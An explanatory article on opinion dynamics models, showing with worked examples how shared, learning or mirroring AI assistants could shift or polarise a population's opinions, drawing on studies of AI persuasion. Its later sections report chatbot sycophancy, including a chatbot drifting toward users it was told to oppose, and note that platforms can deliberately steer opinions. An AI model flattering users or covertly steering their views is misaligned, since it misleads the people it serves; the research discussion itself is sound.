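# What opinion dynamics models predict when many AI persuaders enter a population

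## The models, and how an AI persuader is added to them

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's views change as they influence one another. A modeller gives each person in a population a number for their view, writes a simple mathematical rule for how that number changes after contact with other people, and applies the rule repeatedly until the views settle. *From classical to modern opinion dynamics* (Noorazar, Vixie and colleagues, 2019) traces the approach back at least to a 1956 paper by the psychologist John French. Sociologists, physicists and computer scientists have since added many rules, nearly all of which describe people talking to people. An AI system, by contrast, can talk to a whole population at once and give everyone much the same answer.

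A single AI assistant consulted by a billion people might draw them all towards its own position. If many rival assistants competed to persuade them, their effects might cancel out, or each might win over part of the population. Opinion dynamics models let us calculate the outcome, which depends on the rule they use for how people respond to a view that differs from their own. Five such rules cover most of the models.

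These models represent a person's opinion on one question as a number from 0 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favour). *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from the European Social Survey, which asks people to place themselves between 0 (European unification has gone too far) and 10 (it should go further). An answer of 7 becomes 0.7. The voter model allows only 0 or 1, which suits a referendum or a two-candidate election. Both kinds of scale leave out people's reasons and the links between issues.

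### Averaging: DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen

Suppose people simply average what they hear. The statistician Morris DeGroot set out the best-known version in 1974, with a panel of experts in mind who pool their estimates. In each round, everyone updates at once:

new opinion of person i = w_i1·x_1 + w_i2·x_2 + … + w_in·x_n

Here x_j is the current opinion of person j, and w_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j. No weight is negative, each person's weights add up to 1, and people can give weight to themselves. The weights stay the same from round to round.

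The standard result is consensus. Each new opinion is an average of existing ones, so the highest opinion in the group cannot rise and the lowest cannot fall. If the people at the two ends listen to somebody in common, even through a chain of acquaintances, the range keeps shrinking toward zero. Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (2002), state the exact condition: a group reaches consensus from every possible starting point if and only if, after enough rounds, any two members both put some weight on the same person. They also give an example in which consensus fails. Four people form two pairs, and each person listens only to themselves and their partner. Each pair eventually agrees, but the two pairs generally settle on different opinions.

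The consensus opinion depends on how much weight people give each other's opinions. In the first of those pairs, one member splits their weight equally between the two of them, while the other puts a third on their partner and two thirds on themselves. Their opinions settle at 0.4 times the first member's starting opinion plus 0.6 times the second's. The second member has more influence because they give less weight to their partner.

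Many people found this result too strong. As early as 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson, faced with a whole class of models that ended in universal agreement, wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get the divided communities that field studies kept finding. One answer came from the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, reasoned that whatever formed a person's opinion in the first place (their circumstances, their group) does not stop acting once conversation begins. It goes on pulling in every later round:

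new opinion of person i = λ·s_i + (1 − λ)·(w_i1·x_1 + … + w_in·x_n)

The innate opinion, s_i, is a fixed view that keeps pulling person i back. Stubbornness, λ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a person gives to their innate opinion at each update. The original paper used one weight for the whole group, and later versions let it differ from person to person. The rule is the same as DeGroot's when λ = 0, and the person's opinion never changes when λ = 1.

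To find where opinions settle, set the new opinions equal to the old ones. In matrix form, with W for the table of weights and I for the identity matrix, x = λs + (1 − λ)Wx, and so

settled opinions = λ·(I − (1 − λ)W)⁻¹·s

Expanding the inverse as a series shows that each person's settled opinion is a weighted average of innate opinions. The person's own innate opinion gets weight λ, those of the people they listen to share a weight of λ(1 − λ), those of the people *they* listen to share λ(1 − λ)², and so on. With λ = 0.3, these weights are 0.3, 0.21, 0.147 and so on, and they add up to 1. Influence travels along the network but fades with distance, and each person's own innate opinion always keeps some weight.

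Hegselmann and Krause show that under this rule disagreement lasts unless everyone with some stubbornness agreed to begin with. They repeat an example of Friedkin and Johnsen's in which four people start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75. The third person puts all their weight on themselves and so stays at 75, and the other three all listen to them. Under DeGroot's rule all four would end at 75, because the other three would keep averaging towards the third. An AI persuader with a fixed position behaves like the third person, so any forecast depends heavily on whether people have innate opinions that hold them back.

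### Copying: the voter model

In the voter model, each person holds one of two options, 0 or 1. At each step, a randomly chosen person adopts the option of a randomly chosen neighbour, so the chance that a person switches is proportional to the share of their neighbours who hold the other option. Peralta, Kertész and Iñiguez (2022), in *Opinion dynamics in social networks*, call this mechanism blind imitation. Holley and Liggett (1975), in *Ergodic Theorems for Weakly Interacting Infinite Systems and the Voter Model*, gave the model its name and much of its theory. Peter Clifford and Aidan Sudbury had studied the same process two years earlier as a model of conflict over territory.

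Under this rule, any finite, connected population ends up unanimous, because unanimity is the only state it cannot leave. Which option wins is random. If people influence each other equally, a person in favour is as likely to convert an opponent as the reverse, so the expected share in favour never changes. If 400 people out of 1,000 start in favour, the expected share is still 40% at the end, when the actual share must be either 0 or 100%. The whole population therefore ends up in favour with probability 0.4 and against with probability 0.6.

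In the voter model, the probability that a person holds option 1 after copying is a weighted average of their neighbours' options, the same sum as in the DeGroot model. The two models therefore have the same average, but people in the DeGroot model converge on an intermediate opinion, while everyone in the voter model ends up with the same option. On an infinite grid, people may never all agree, and the outcome depends on the number of dimensions: in one or two, ever larger blocks of agreement form, and in three or more, the two options coexist indefinitely.

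### Listening only to nearby views: Deffuant and Hegselmann-Krause

Under both kinds of rule so far, people can take any view into account, however far it is from their own. Around 2000, two groups of researchers each replaced that assumption with a confidence range, ε, the largest difference of opinion at which a person still takes another's view into account.

The French modeller Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues had farmers in mind, who were deciding whether to adopt greener practices under a new European agricultural policy. In *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (2000), Deffuant, Neau and colleagues have two random people meet at each step. If their opinions differ by less than ε, each moves towards the other by a fraction μ of the gap, where μ is at most one half:

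x → x + μ·(x′ − x) and x′ → x′ + μ·(x − x′)

If two people's opinions differ by more than ε, neither changes. With ε = 0.2 and μ = 0.5, people at 0.40 and 0.50 both move to 0.45, while people at 0.30 and 0.60 stay where they are. ε determines how many opinion groups remain, and μ mostly affects how long opinions take to settle.

When opinions start out evenly spread over the scale, the population gathers into about 1/(2ε) clusters, rounded down, which gives five at ε = 0.1 and two at ε = 0.2. Deffuant and colleagues give a rough geometric reason. A cluster absorbs everyone within ε on either side, so neighbouring clusters must be at least 2ε apart, and the outermost ones about ε from the ends of the scale. The clusters form because any small bump in the initial spread draws in people from both sides, so it grows and leaves few people with opinions near it. In a follow-up, *Interacting Agents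 and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues found a single cluster at the initial average once ε passed 0.3.

In another result that bears on AI, the follow-up found that a few participants who could talk to both sides of a divide were enough to close it, given time. Weisbuch and colleagues simulated 200 people, 192 with a narrow range of 0.2 and 8 with a wide range of 0.4. Two camps formed, near 0.35 and 0.75, and looked stable for a while. But the eight open-minded people kept talking to both camps and slowly pulled them together until they were close enough to merge, which took about 60 meetings per person.

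Rainer Hegselmann, a philosopher, and Ulrich Krause, a mathematician, changed the form of contact. In their rule people do not meet in pairs. Everyone looks at the whole population at once, picks out all the opinions within ε of their own (their own included), and moves to the plain average of those:

new opinion of person i = average of all x_j with |x_i − x_j| ≤ ε

Hegselmann and Krause ran this model with 625 simulated people whose starting opinions were random. The runs ended with 38 separate opinions at ε = 0.01, two camps at ε = 0.15, and consensus at ε = 0.25, and each settled in fewer than 15 rounds. Repeated runs, 50 for each of 40 values of ε, showed the same shift from many opinions to two camps to consensus as ε increased.

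In the middle case, they explain, people at the edges of the scale have neighbours on one side only, so they move inwards at once. Opinions bunch up there, and the bunches attract people nearer the middle, where opinions are sparser. Eventually a gap wider than ε opens in the centre. When everyone has the same range, the gap never closes, because nobody on one side takes account of anyone on the other, even indirectly.

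In their simulations, if people accept views further to the right of their own than to the left, the whole population drifts right even without a persuader. Any consensus it reaches is then right of centre.

### What changes when an AI joins

Each of these rules can already include a participant that influences others and never changes its own view, here called a *fixed-opinion source*. The literature also uses "stubborn agent", "zealot" and "leader". Noorazar and colleagues complain that these terms are used inconsistently, because some authors call a person stubborn who only leans towards their initial view. Noorazar and colleagues use "media" for a fully stubborn participant with a direct link to everybody, which describes a shared assistant well.

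Three numbers describe an AI persuader in what follows. Its *position*, p, is the opinion it pushes, between 0 and 1. Its *AI weight*, a, is the share of the social influence on a person that comes from the AI system and not from other people. Its *reach* is the fraction of the population that it influences at all. In the Friedkin-Johnsen rule the first two go in like this:

new opinion = λ·s + (1 − λ)·[(1 − a)·(average of the people listened to) + a·p]

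Suppose a person has an innate opinion of 0.2 and a stubbornness of 0.3, and listens to people whose opinions average 0.3. Without AI, their next opinion is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.27. If they also listen to an AI assistant at position 0.8 with an AI weight of 0.1, the social part rises from 0.3 to 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35. Their next opinion is then 0.305, so the assistant has moved them by 0.035 in one round. Stubbornness reduces the influence of the AI and of other people by the same proportion, because the model first gives weight λ to the innate opinion and then splits the remaining 1 − λ between them.

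Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) derive this form in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They consider AI systems that stand between people, such as a feature that polishes a user's post before others read it or one that explains a post to its readers. They had nine language models rewrite human posts on contested topics and found that the rewriting shifted the opinions in consistent directions, even when the models were instructed to preserve the meaning. They then modelled the simplest such shift, in which a post that expresses opinion x reaches its readers as m·x + (1 − m)·p, a mixture of what the writer meant and the opinion p that the AI treats as neutral. Substituting this into the Friedkin-Johnsen rule and collecting terms gives the formula above with a = 1 − m. They describe the AI as an "invisible neighbor" with a persistent opinion, linked to every person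 in the network.

The same formula works for an assistant that people consult directly, since the math is the same whether the 10% comes from conversations with a chatbot or from a slant in friends' posts. The source does affect how many people the AI influences. In the simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues, only some users have their posts edited, but the people who read those posts are affected whether or not they use the feature themselves. If the editing has a strength of 0.1 and half of the influence on a reader comes from people who use it, that reader's AI weight is 0.05.

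The other rules take an AI in the same spirit.

| Rule | One round with an AI persuader at position p |
|---|---|
| DeGroot | The person averages, with weight 1 − a on people and a on p |
| Friedkin-Johnsen | The same average, and then the pull back to the innate opinion |
| Voter | With probability a the person copies the AI's option, otherwise that of a neighbour |
| Deffuant | A share a of the person's meetings is with the AI; only the person moves, and only if p is within ε |
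| Hegselmann-Krause | The AI counts as several extra people, for anyone within ε of p |

In the averaging and copying rules, the modeller sets an AI's reach directly. In the last two rows, where people have a confidence range, its reach also depends on the position it takes. With opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.2, a persuader at 0.5 can influence the 40% of people between 0.3 and 0.7, but one at 0.9 can influence only the 30% above 0.7. In the Hegselmann-Krause rule, the AI weight also varies from person to person. If an AI counts as five people, its weight is 5/25 = 0.2 for someone with 20 opinions in range, their own included, and 5/10 = 0.5 for someone with only five. The weight is therefore largest for people in thinly populated parts of the scale.

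A *shared assistant* is one source that reaches everyone. *Competing persuaders* are several sources with different positions, each with its own weight and reach. In the averaging rules, the single term a·p becomes the sum a₁·p₁ + a₂·p₂ + … over the persuaders that reach the person. Peralta and colleagues show a small example, unrelated to AI, with 1,000 people who have a confidence range and two "opinion leaders" whose opinions are fixed at 0.7 and 0.1. The second leader meets people four times as often as the first.

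A fair comparison of one AI persuader with many holds the total AI weight constant and divides it among the persuaders. Ten assistants with an AI weight of 0.1 each have ten times the total influence of one assistant with a weight of 0.1, so any difference in the outcome could come entirely from the amount of persuasion rather than the number of persuaders.

The effect of removing the AI also depends on the rule. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, opinions settle at a single resting point that depends partly on people's innate opinions and not on where they start. If the AI is removed, everyone drifts back to where they would have been without it. People in the DeGroot model have no innate opinions to pull them back, so the AI's effect on them persists. Deciding which model is closer to the truth requires evidence about how people behave.

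Treating the AI's opinion as a fixed value p is also a simplification, because an assistant that leans towards whatever view its user already holds has no single p. The slants Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated from real rewritten posts did not follow a straight line. When the model used those curves, some individuals' opinions never settled, although the population's average did.

### An illustrative population: two communities

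The population below is an invented example for trying out all the models. Its numbers are round and don't come from measurements.

Two communities of equal size disagree about some question. In community A everyone has an innate opinion of 0.2, and in community B everyone has 0.6. Stubbornness is 0.3 throughout. People get 90% of their social influence from their own community and 10% from the other. Since everyone within a community is alike, two numbers, A and B, describe the whole population. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule without AI is then:

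next A = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × (0.9·A + 0.1·B) = 0.06 + 0.63·A + 0.07·B

next B = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × (0.9·B + 0.1·A) = 0.18 + 0.63·B + 0.07·A

Both communities start at their innate opinions. After one round, A is at 0.228 and B is at 0.572. After two rounds they are at 0.244 and 0.556, and after three they are at 0.252 and 0.548. The steps get smaller because the pull back toward people's innate opinions grows as they move away from them.

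For the resting point, set next A equal to A and next B equal to B. Adding the two equations gives A + B = 0.24 + 0.70·(A + B), so A + B = 0.24/0.30 = 0.80, and the average opinion is 0.40. That is also the average of the innate opinions. The two communities influence each other equally, so talk alone moves the average nowhere. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives B − A = 0.12 + 0.56·(B − A), so B − A = 0.12/0.44 ≈ 0.273. Half of that gap lies on each side of the average:

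A ≈ 0.264 and B ≈ 0.536

Conversation has closed about a third of the original gap of 0.4, and the rest is permanent. The size of the remaining gap depends on both people's stubbornness and how much of their influence comes from their own community. If people mixed freely, with half of their influence from each community, the gap would be 0.12. If the communities never spoke, it would stay at 0.4. If people still took 90% of their influence from their own community but stubbornness were lowered to 0.1, the gap would be about 0.14.

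The other rules give different results for the same two communities. Under DeGroot's rule, the gap shrinks by a fifth in every round, and everyone ends at 0.40. In the voter model, the innate opinions are treated as shares, with 20% of A and 60% of B in favour at the start. Everyone eventually agrees, in favour with probability 0.4 and against with probability 0.6. Hegselmann and Krause's rule doesn't use the 90% figure, and the outcome depends on the confidence range ε. If ε is below 0.4, neither community influences the other and no opinions change. If ε is 0.4 or above, everyone moves to 0.40 in the first round.

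An AI persuader at position p, with AI weight a, turns the two Friedkin-Johnsen equations into:

next A = 0.06 + 0.7 × [(1 − a)·(0.9·A + 0.1·B) + a·p]

next B = 0.18 + 0.7 × [(1 − a)·(0.9·B + 0.1·A) + a·p]

A shared assistant has the same a and p in both lines. A persuader that reaches only community A has a = 0 in the second line, but it can still influence B indirectly, because B takes 10% of its influence from A.

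## One shared assistant draws opinions toward its own position

If everyone in a population consults the same AI assistant, their opinions should gather near its position over time, because people pull one another in many directions while the assistant pulls all of them toward one point. How far the models support this forecast depends on where the assistant's position comes from. The assistant might give everyone the same fixed answer, learn its answers from its users, or repeat each user's view back to them.

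### An assistant with a fixed position

Under two of the five rules, an assistant with a fixed position eventually brings everyone to that position. People in the DeGroot model have no innate opinions, so they all converge on a source that never changes its opinion. A smaller AI weight only makes this take longer. In the voter model, people sometimes copy the assistant but it never copies them, so everyone in a finite population eventually adopts the assistant's option.

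The Friedkin-Johnsen rule is a harder test, because innate opinions keep pulling people back. Tsirtsis and colleagues solved it for their post-editing AI, which acts on the network like one extra neighbour with a fixed opinion. Assume that everyone has the same stubbornness and that nobody carries more total weight with others than anyone else does. Talk among people then leaves the population's average opinion, X, where it was. Only the innate opinions, whose average is S, and the AI act on it:

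next X = λ·S + (1 − λ)·[(1 − a)·X + a·p]

Setting next X equal to X and rearranging gives the long-run shift:

X − S = (1 − λ)·a·(p − S) / (λ + (1 − λ)·a)

The term a·(p − S) is the shift that the AI causes directly, before people influence one another. For an AI that edits posts, it is the average difference between the opinion that writers meant to express and the opinion that readers see. Dividing the long-run shift by this direct shift gives the amplification factor:

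amplification factor = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)·a)

In the two-community example, friends whose views have already moved amplify the assistant's influence. The average innate opinion is 0.4 and stubbornness is 0.3. An assistant at 0.8 with an AI weight of 0.1 produces a direct shift of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, which stubbornness reduces to 0.028 in the first round. In the second round, the assistant adds another 0.028 and friends pass on 63% of the first round's shift. Over many rounds, the total shift approaches 0.028 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 0.028/0.37, or about 0.076. This is 1.9 times the direct shift and moves the average from 0.40 to 0.476. About nine tenths of the move happens in the first five rounds.

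| Stubbornness | Factor at a = 0.01 | Factor at a = 0.1 | Factor at a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The factor is highest for weak assistants, because a strong assistant moves opinions mostly through its direct influence, and people's influence on each other adds little. A high factor can therefore go with a small effect. At a stubbornness of 0.3, an AI weight of 0.01 moves the average opinion in the example by less than 0.01, while a weight of 0.5 moves it by more than 0.2. Once people give about half their weight to their innate opinions, the network damps the assistant's effect instead of amplifying it.

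Real networks don't meet the formula's assumptions, since some users have far more followers than others. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links. They gave each simulated user an innate opinion near 0.25 or 0.75 and sent all posts from a chosen share of users through an AI editor. The editor shifted opinions along curves they had estimated from one of Google's Gemma models, whose leanings resembled those of the other language models they tested. In the abortion simulations, 40% of users started on the favourable side. The average opinion stayed on the unfavourable side when nobody used the editor and rose as more users adopted it.

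They then held adoption at 60% and varied people's stubbornness and the share who started out in favour. The long-run shift was always in the direction of the editor's bias and peaked at 8.9 times the average direct bias. It was strongest when the population was almost evenly divided and the editor favoured the slightly smaller side. Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

The 8.9 figure is a ratio, and it is the top of a range. The formula can produce a factor that high only if stubbornness is about 0.1 or lower, meaning people give about nine tenths or more of their weight to what they hear. The network and the editing curves come from data, but the stubbornness and the rule for how people respond are assumptions. The simulations show that a real network's shape doesn't prevent amplification, but not how much amplification to expect.

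The assistant does much less to bring the two communities together than it does to move them. Subtracting the equation for A from the equation for B gives

B − A = 0.12 + 0.504·(B − A)

so the gap settles at 0.12/0.496 ≈ 0.242, down from 0.273 without the assistant. Community A ends at about 0.355 and B at about 0.597. The average has risen by 0.076 and the gap has shrunk by only 0.031.

An assistant at 0.8 is above both communities, so it mostly moves them up together. In the first round it raises A by 0.0356 and B by 0.0204, and only the difference between these shifts narrows the gap. Conversation then amplifies the shared shift more than the narrowing. When both communities move up, so does everyone a person listens to, and 63% of the shift carries over into the next round. Only about 50% of a change in the gap carries over, because each community takes a tenth of its human influence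 from the other.

The assistant's position doesn't affect the gap, because the term a·p is the same for both communities and cancels when we subtract. An assistant at 0, 0.4 or 1 would also leave a gap of 0.242. The gap narrows because everyone now takes a tenth of their social influence from the same source. Even an assistant that replaced all other social influence would leave a gap of 0.12, since people would still put a weight of 0.3 on innate opinions that lie 0.4 apart.

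If people ignore views far from their own, a shared assistant can push their opinions further apart. With a confidence range of 0.3, community B at 0.6 responds to an assistant at 0.8, but community A at 0.2 does not. B moves to 0.8 and A stays where it is, so the gap between them grows from 0.4 to 0.6. The forecast that opinions converge on the assistant therefore holds only if people give some weight to views that start out far from their own.

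One large experiment suggests that many people move toward an assistant's position. About 2,500 participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking with the help of a biased AI, and The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026) reports that their views largely "converged toward the platform's position". The AI moved people more than similar suggestions in static text did, and telling participants about the bias, before or after the task, did not reduce the effect. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* adds that the suggestions could shift the views even of users who ignored them. These results concern the AI's direct influence, which is only the first step in the model. Amplification comes afterwards, when participants talk to other people.

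### An assistant that learns from its users

Few assistants have a position that somebody wrote down in advance. Companies train them partly on what people write and which answers users prefer, so users also influence the assistant. Such an assistant could make people's opinions more alike even if it had no view of its own to promote.

Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, model a platform that only tries to predict correctly. It might be a video site that estimates each user's view on smoking and recommends content to match. The prediction influences the user, the user talks to friends, and the platform then observes the resulting opinions and updates its predictions. Each cycle starts from a mixture of the innate opinion and the prediction:

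starting opinion of person i = (1 − b)·s_i + b·(prediction for person i)

The platform's pull, b, is a number between 0 and 1. People then talk under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, but they are anchored to this starting opinion instead of their innate one. In the basic version the platform predicts perfectly, so its next prediction for each person is the opinion they held at the end of the last cycle.

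In this model, showing people exactly what they already think brings them together. Suppose b = 0.9 for the two communities and each conversation runs until opinions settle. The first conversation narrows the gap between them from 0.4 to 0.273. The platform records the narrower gap and feeds it back, so the next conversation starts from a gap of 0.285 and ends at 0.195. The one after that ends at 0.147. Each conversation removes some of the remaining disagreement, and the platform carries most of that reduction into the next one, until the gap settles at about 0.07. At b = 0.5 it settles at 0.207, and as b approaches 1 it disappears.

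Wu and colleagues prove the general result that if everyone in a connected network has the same number of connections and the same susceptibility, a stronger pull from the platform always reduces the variance of opinions and leaves the average unchanged. As the pull approaches its maximum, the population approaches consensus, even though people remain somewhat stubborn in each conversation. This also holds on more general networks. In effect, the predictions wear away the innate opinions that sustain disagreement in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, and the model slowly turns into DeGroot's. The consensus comes from the users' own opinions, so the platform makes them more alike without moving the average toward any position chosen by its owner.

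When a platform lacks data on some users, its predictions link people who have never met. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026) gives an example from shopping. Someone views five products and buys a laptop, and a stranger who views the same five the next day probably gets a recommendation for that laptop. In the paper's model, the platform predicts that any user it can't observe will hold the average opinion of the users it can. Wu and colleagues show that even a person who never listens to friends will change their opinion when an observed user's innate opinion changes, because the change reaches them through the prediction.

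The loop also strengthens deliberate steering. If the platform always predicts the same chosen opinion for one person and predicts accurately for everyone else, the accurate predictions help spread that opinion. The person's friends shift a little toward it, and the platform records their new view and repeats it back to them. A study that measured only the targeted person or one cycle of conversation would underestimate the total effect.

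Their simulations used 1,789 Yelp users who had all reviewed the same oyster restaurant and 2,163 members of the social network Pokec. Starting opinions came from the reviews on Yelp and from profile texts about smoking on Pokec. When the platform supplied all of users' starting opinions, the variance in the Yelp network fell almost to zero with all four prediction methods, including a plain average and standard machine learning. As before, the networks are real but the influence is assumed. The platform's pull averaged about 0.9 in most runs. The two-community example shows how much this value matters, since a pull of 0.5 closes only about a quarter of the gap that conversation alone leaves.

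In Wu and colleagues' model, people grow alike, but the model includes no fact they could be wrong about. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, asked whether an AI that learns from its users could leave a whole population certain of something false. In their model, N participants, one AI and N − 1 people, try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone receives a new, noisy measurement of it each round. A belief consists of an estimate and a level of confidence. To combine beliefs, participants average the estimates, weighted by confidence, and add the confidences. People don't talk to one another. They report their beliefs to the AI, which combines them and sends back the result.

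Adding confidences together is correct when the sources are independent, but in this loop the AI's belief already contains what each user told it earlier. A user who treats the AI as an independent source therefore counts their own evidence twice. The user then reports the inflated confidence to the AI, which treats it as new evidence and passes it to the other users.

Whether this matters depends on how much the two sides trust each other. Let u be the weight that the AI gives to each person's reported confidence, and v the weight that each person gives to the AI's. If every person holds one unit of confidence, the AI collects (N − 1)·u units, and each person then gets (N − 1)·u·v units back. The critical condition is

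(N − 1)·u·v = 1

Below this threshold, the effect of recounting old evidence fades and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. Above it, confidence grows exponentially with each pass round the loop, while new measurements add only a constant amount per round. The errors of the first few rounds therefore dominate, and later evidence can't correct them. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations on each side of the threshold and found that the estimates approached the truth when (N − 1)·u·v was 0.9, while every run settled on a false value when it was 1.1.

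With one AI and 100 people (N = 101), lock-in follows if u and v both exceed 0.1, meaning that the AI and the people each give the other's reported confidence more than a tenth of its full weight. The threshold would be far lower for an assistant with millions of users. But the result assumes that the AI treats 100 users as 100 separate sources whose confidence it can add up. If it gives its users a combined weight of 1, as it would by averaging them, then u = 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes v > 1, so people would have to trust the assistant more than their own evidence, however many of them there were. Qiu and colleagues note that people usually give each member of a group less weight as the group grows.

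They also built a version that used ordinary language. One of OpenAI's small models, GPT-4.1 nano, played both 100 people, each with a written opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, and the authority they consulted. The authority read all 100 opinions and issued a summary, and the simulated people revised their views according to how much the instructions told them to trust it. On all four topics, the group ended close to 0.1 or 0.9. On the legacy of the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two camps with an average near 0.5 and ended around 0.9.

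Repeated averaging can't explain this, since it would have left the group near 0.5. Something in how the language model summarised or revised opinions pushed the group to one end. Because the same model played both sides, we can't infer from the simulation whether real people would follow the authority there. But it suggests that a learning assistant may not be the neutral recorder that Wu and colleagues assume.

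Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over a year. They extracted millions of concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree from general to specific. Their measure of diversity is high when two concepts picked at random from users' messages are far apart in the tree. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

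Among these value-laden concepts, diversity fell over time for people using GPT-4 and rose for people using GPT-3.5. Across all concepts, it fell for both groups. Qiu and colleagues suggest that diversity may have risen because users learned to do more things with the chatbot, which works against lock-in.

They also tested for a sudden bend in the trend on the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model, reasoning that most other influences change gradually. The trend in the diversity of value-laden messages bent downward at all three. One alternative measure showed an upward bend at the last switch, though it was not quite significant. They then followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who was writing. All six versions of that analysis showed a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

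This is weak evidence for lock-in. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides being trained on more recent human text, and any of these could change what people ask about. People could also discuss fewer topics and still disagree about them as much as before. Qiu and colleagues call their results preliminary and say that AI companies, which could run randomised experiments on their own users, are better placed to find the cause.

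### An assistant that mirrors each user

Many chatbots tend to agree with the person they are talking to, a habit that researchers call sycophancy. To model a perfect mirror, replace the assistant's position p with the person's own current opinion:

new opinion = λ·s + (1 − λ)·[(1 − a)·(average of the people listened to) + a·(own current opinion)]

An assistant that mirrors each person's current opinion only shifts weight from other people to that person's own opinion. In the two-community example, a mirror with an AI weight of 0.1 leaves the average at 0.40 and widens the gap slightly, from 0.273 to 0.282, and a weight of 0.5 widens it to 0.324. An assistant that repeated people's innate opinions would preserve more disagreement, with a gap of 0.298 at a weight of 0.1, because it would act exactly like extra stubbornness. In DeGroot's model, a mirror only delays consensus. One company could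 therefore supply a mirroring assistant to the whole population without creating a common influence on it.

The platform in Wu and colleagues' model of predictive loops also repeats people's own opinions to them, yet it pulls them together. In that model, the repetition takes the place of people's innate opinions, which had kept them apart, and conversation then brings them closer. When the repetition instead takes the place of conversation with other people, it protects disagreement, because people hear less from the other side. A forecast for an assistant that repeats its users' opinions therefore depends on whether people consult it instead of talking to others or instead of relying on their own convictions.

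In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026, Jiang, Guo and colleagues measured how far a chatbot moves toward its user. They recruited 266 Americans and assigned each one of 50 controversial topics. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue against the participant's view for at least ten minutes. A control group instead read a static statement of the opposing view.

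On a five-point scale, people who debated the chatbot changed their opinion by 0.12 points more than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot's position moved by 1.2 points, and the average distance between person and chatbot fell from 3.46 points to 1.71. A personalised version, which was given the participant's background and earlier answers, moved by about 1.5 points and also had no clear effect on people's opinions. Across both versions, the distance narrowed in 133 of 166 conversations without the two sides swapping positions, and in 89 of those the chatbot moved more than the person. Participants underestimated this movement.

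The chatbot was instructed to hold the opposite view and still gave up about a third of the initial distance in one conversation. Because it mirrored people only partly, a mixture of a fixed position and a mirror describes it better. If the assistant at 0.8 in the two-community example concedes a third of the distance to each user, the average settles at 0.454 instead of 0.476, and the gap at 0.254 instead of 0.242. The assistant still has more than two thirds of its effect on the average. However, people's opinions moved little in the experiment, which implies a small AI weight, at least for a single short debate. The experiment also didn't test months of use, during which a chatbot that drifts toward its user might strengthen the user's original view.

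An assistant can also affect opinions by changing who talks to whom. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026), 711 people discussed political topics in small chat rooms over four short rounds and could switch rooms. Some received AI message suggestions based on their own stance, and the sorting of people into rooms by opinion remained largely unchanged. Others received suggestions that also took account of the views of the rest of the room, and sorting fell, apparently because conversations in mixed groups stayed friendly. It fell even though many participants used few or none of the suggestions.

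In the two-community example, this corresponds to the 10% of influence that each community takes from the other. If help with writing raised that share to 20%, the gap would fall from 0.273 to 0.207, a bigger drop than the fixed assistant at 0.8 produced. An assistant could therefore reduce disagreement without promoting any opinion by keeping people who disagree in the same conversation.

### Whether a moderate assistant would reduce extremism

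Some people argue that one assistant drawing a whole population toward its position could be an improvement if that position is moderate and well informed, though the prospect usually sounds like a danger. John Burn-Murdoch made this case in the Financial Times on 28 March 2026, describing AI chatbots as depolarising and "technocratising", meaning that they push people toward expert opinion. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word "technocratising" to an essay Dan Williams published earlier in March.

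Burn-Murdoch used answers to policy and social questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, to test how popular chatbots steer conversations. According to the extract in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, all the chatbots nudged people away from the most extreme positions. xAI's Grok guided conversations toward the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek guided them toward the centre-left. Burn-Murdoch reports that the result held after accounting for sycophancy, and that hardliners on both sides still moved toward the centre on average when the chatbot knew their politics.

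In a critique for UnHerd (2026), James Rosen-Birch points out that language models played the users in the test, half of them with instructions about what to believe. The analysis estimated each user's new opinion by giving the user's starting view a weight of 80% and the chatbot's response a weight of 20%, which is one step of DeGroot's rule with an AI weight of 0.2. If a chatbot gives everyone the same answer, this step shrinks the distance between any two users by a fifth, whatever the answer is. The analysis therefore can't show that chatbots depolarise people. It can show where the chatbots' positions lie, and the forecast for a fixed assistant depends on that position, p.

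UnHerd also objects that the 20% figure has no good basis, because the study Burn-Murdoch cited for it tested models that were instructed to persuade, which ordinary chatbots are not. This objection seems right. Rosen-Birch's further complaint that the article ignores sycophancy is less fair, because Burn-Murdoch says he allowed for it. However, simulated users may be a poor test of how much chatbots defer to real ones.

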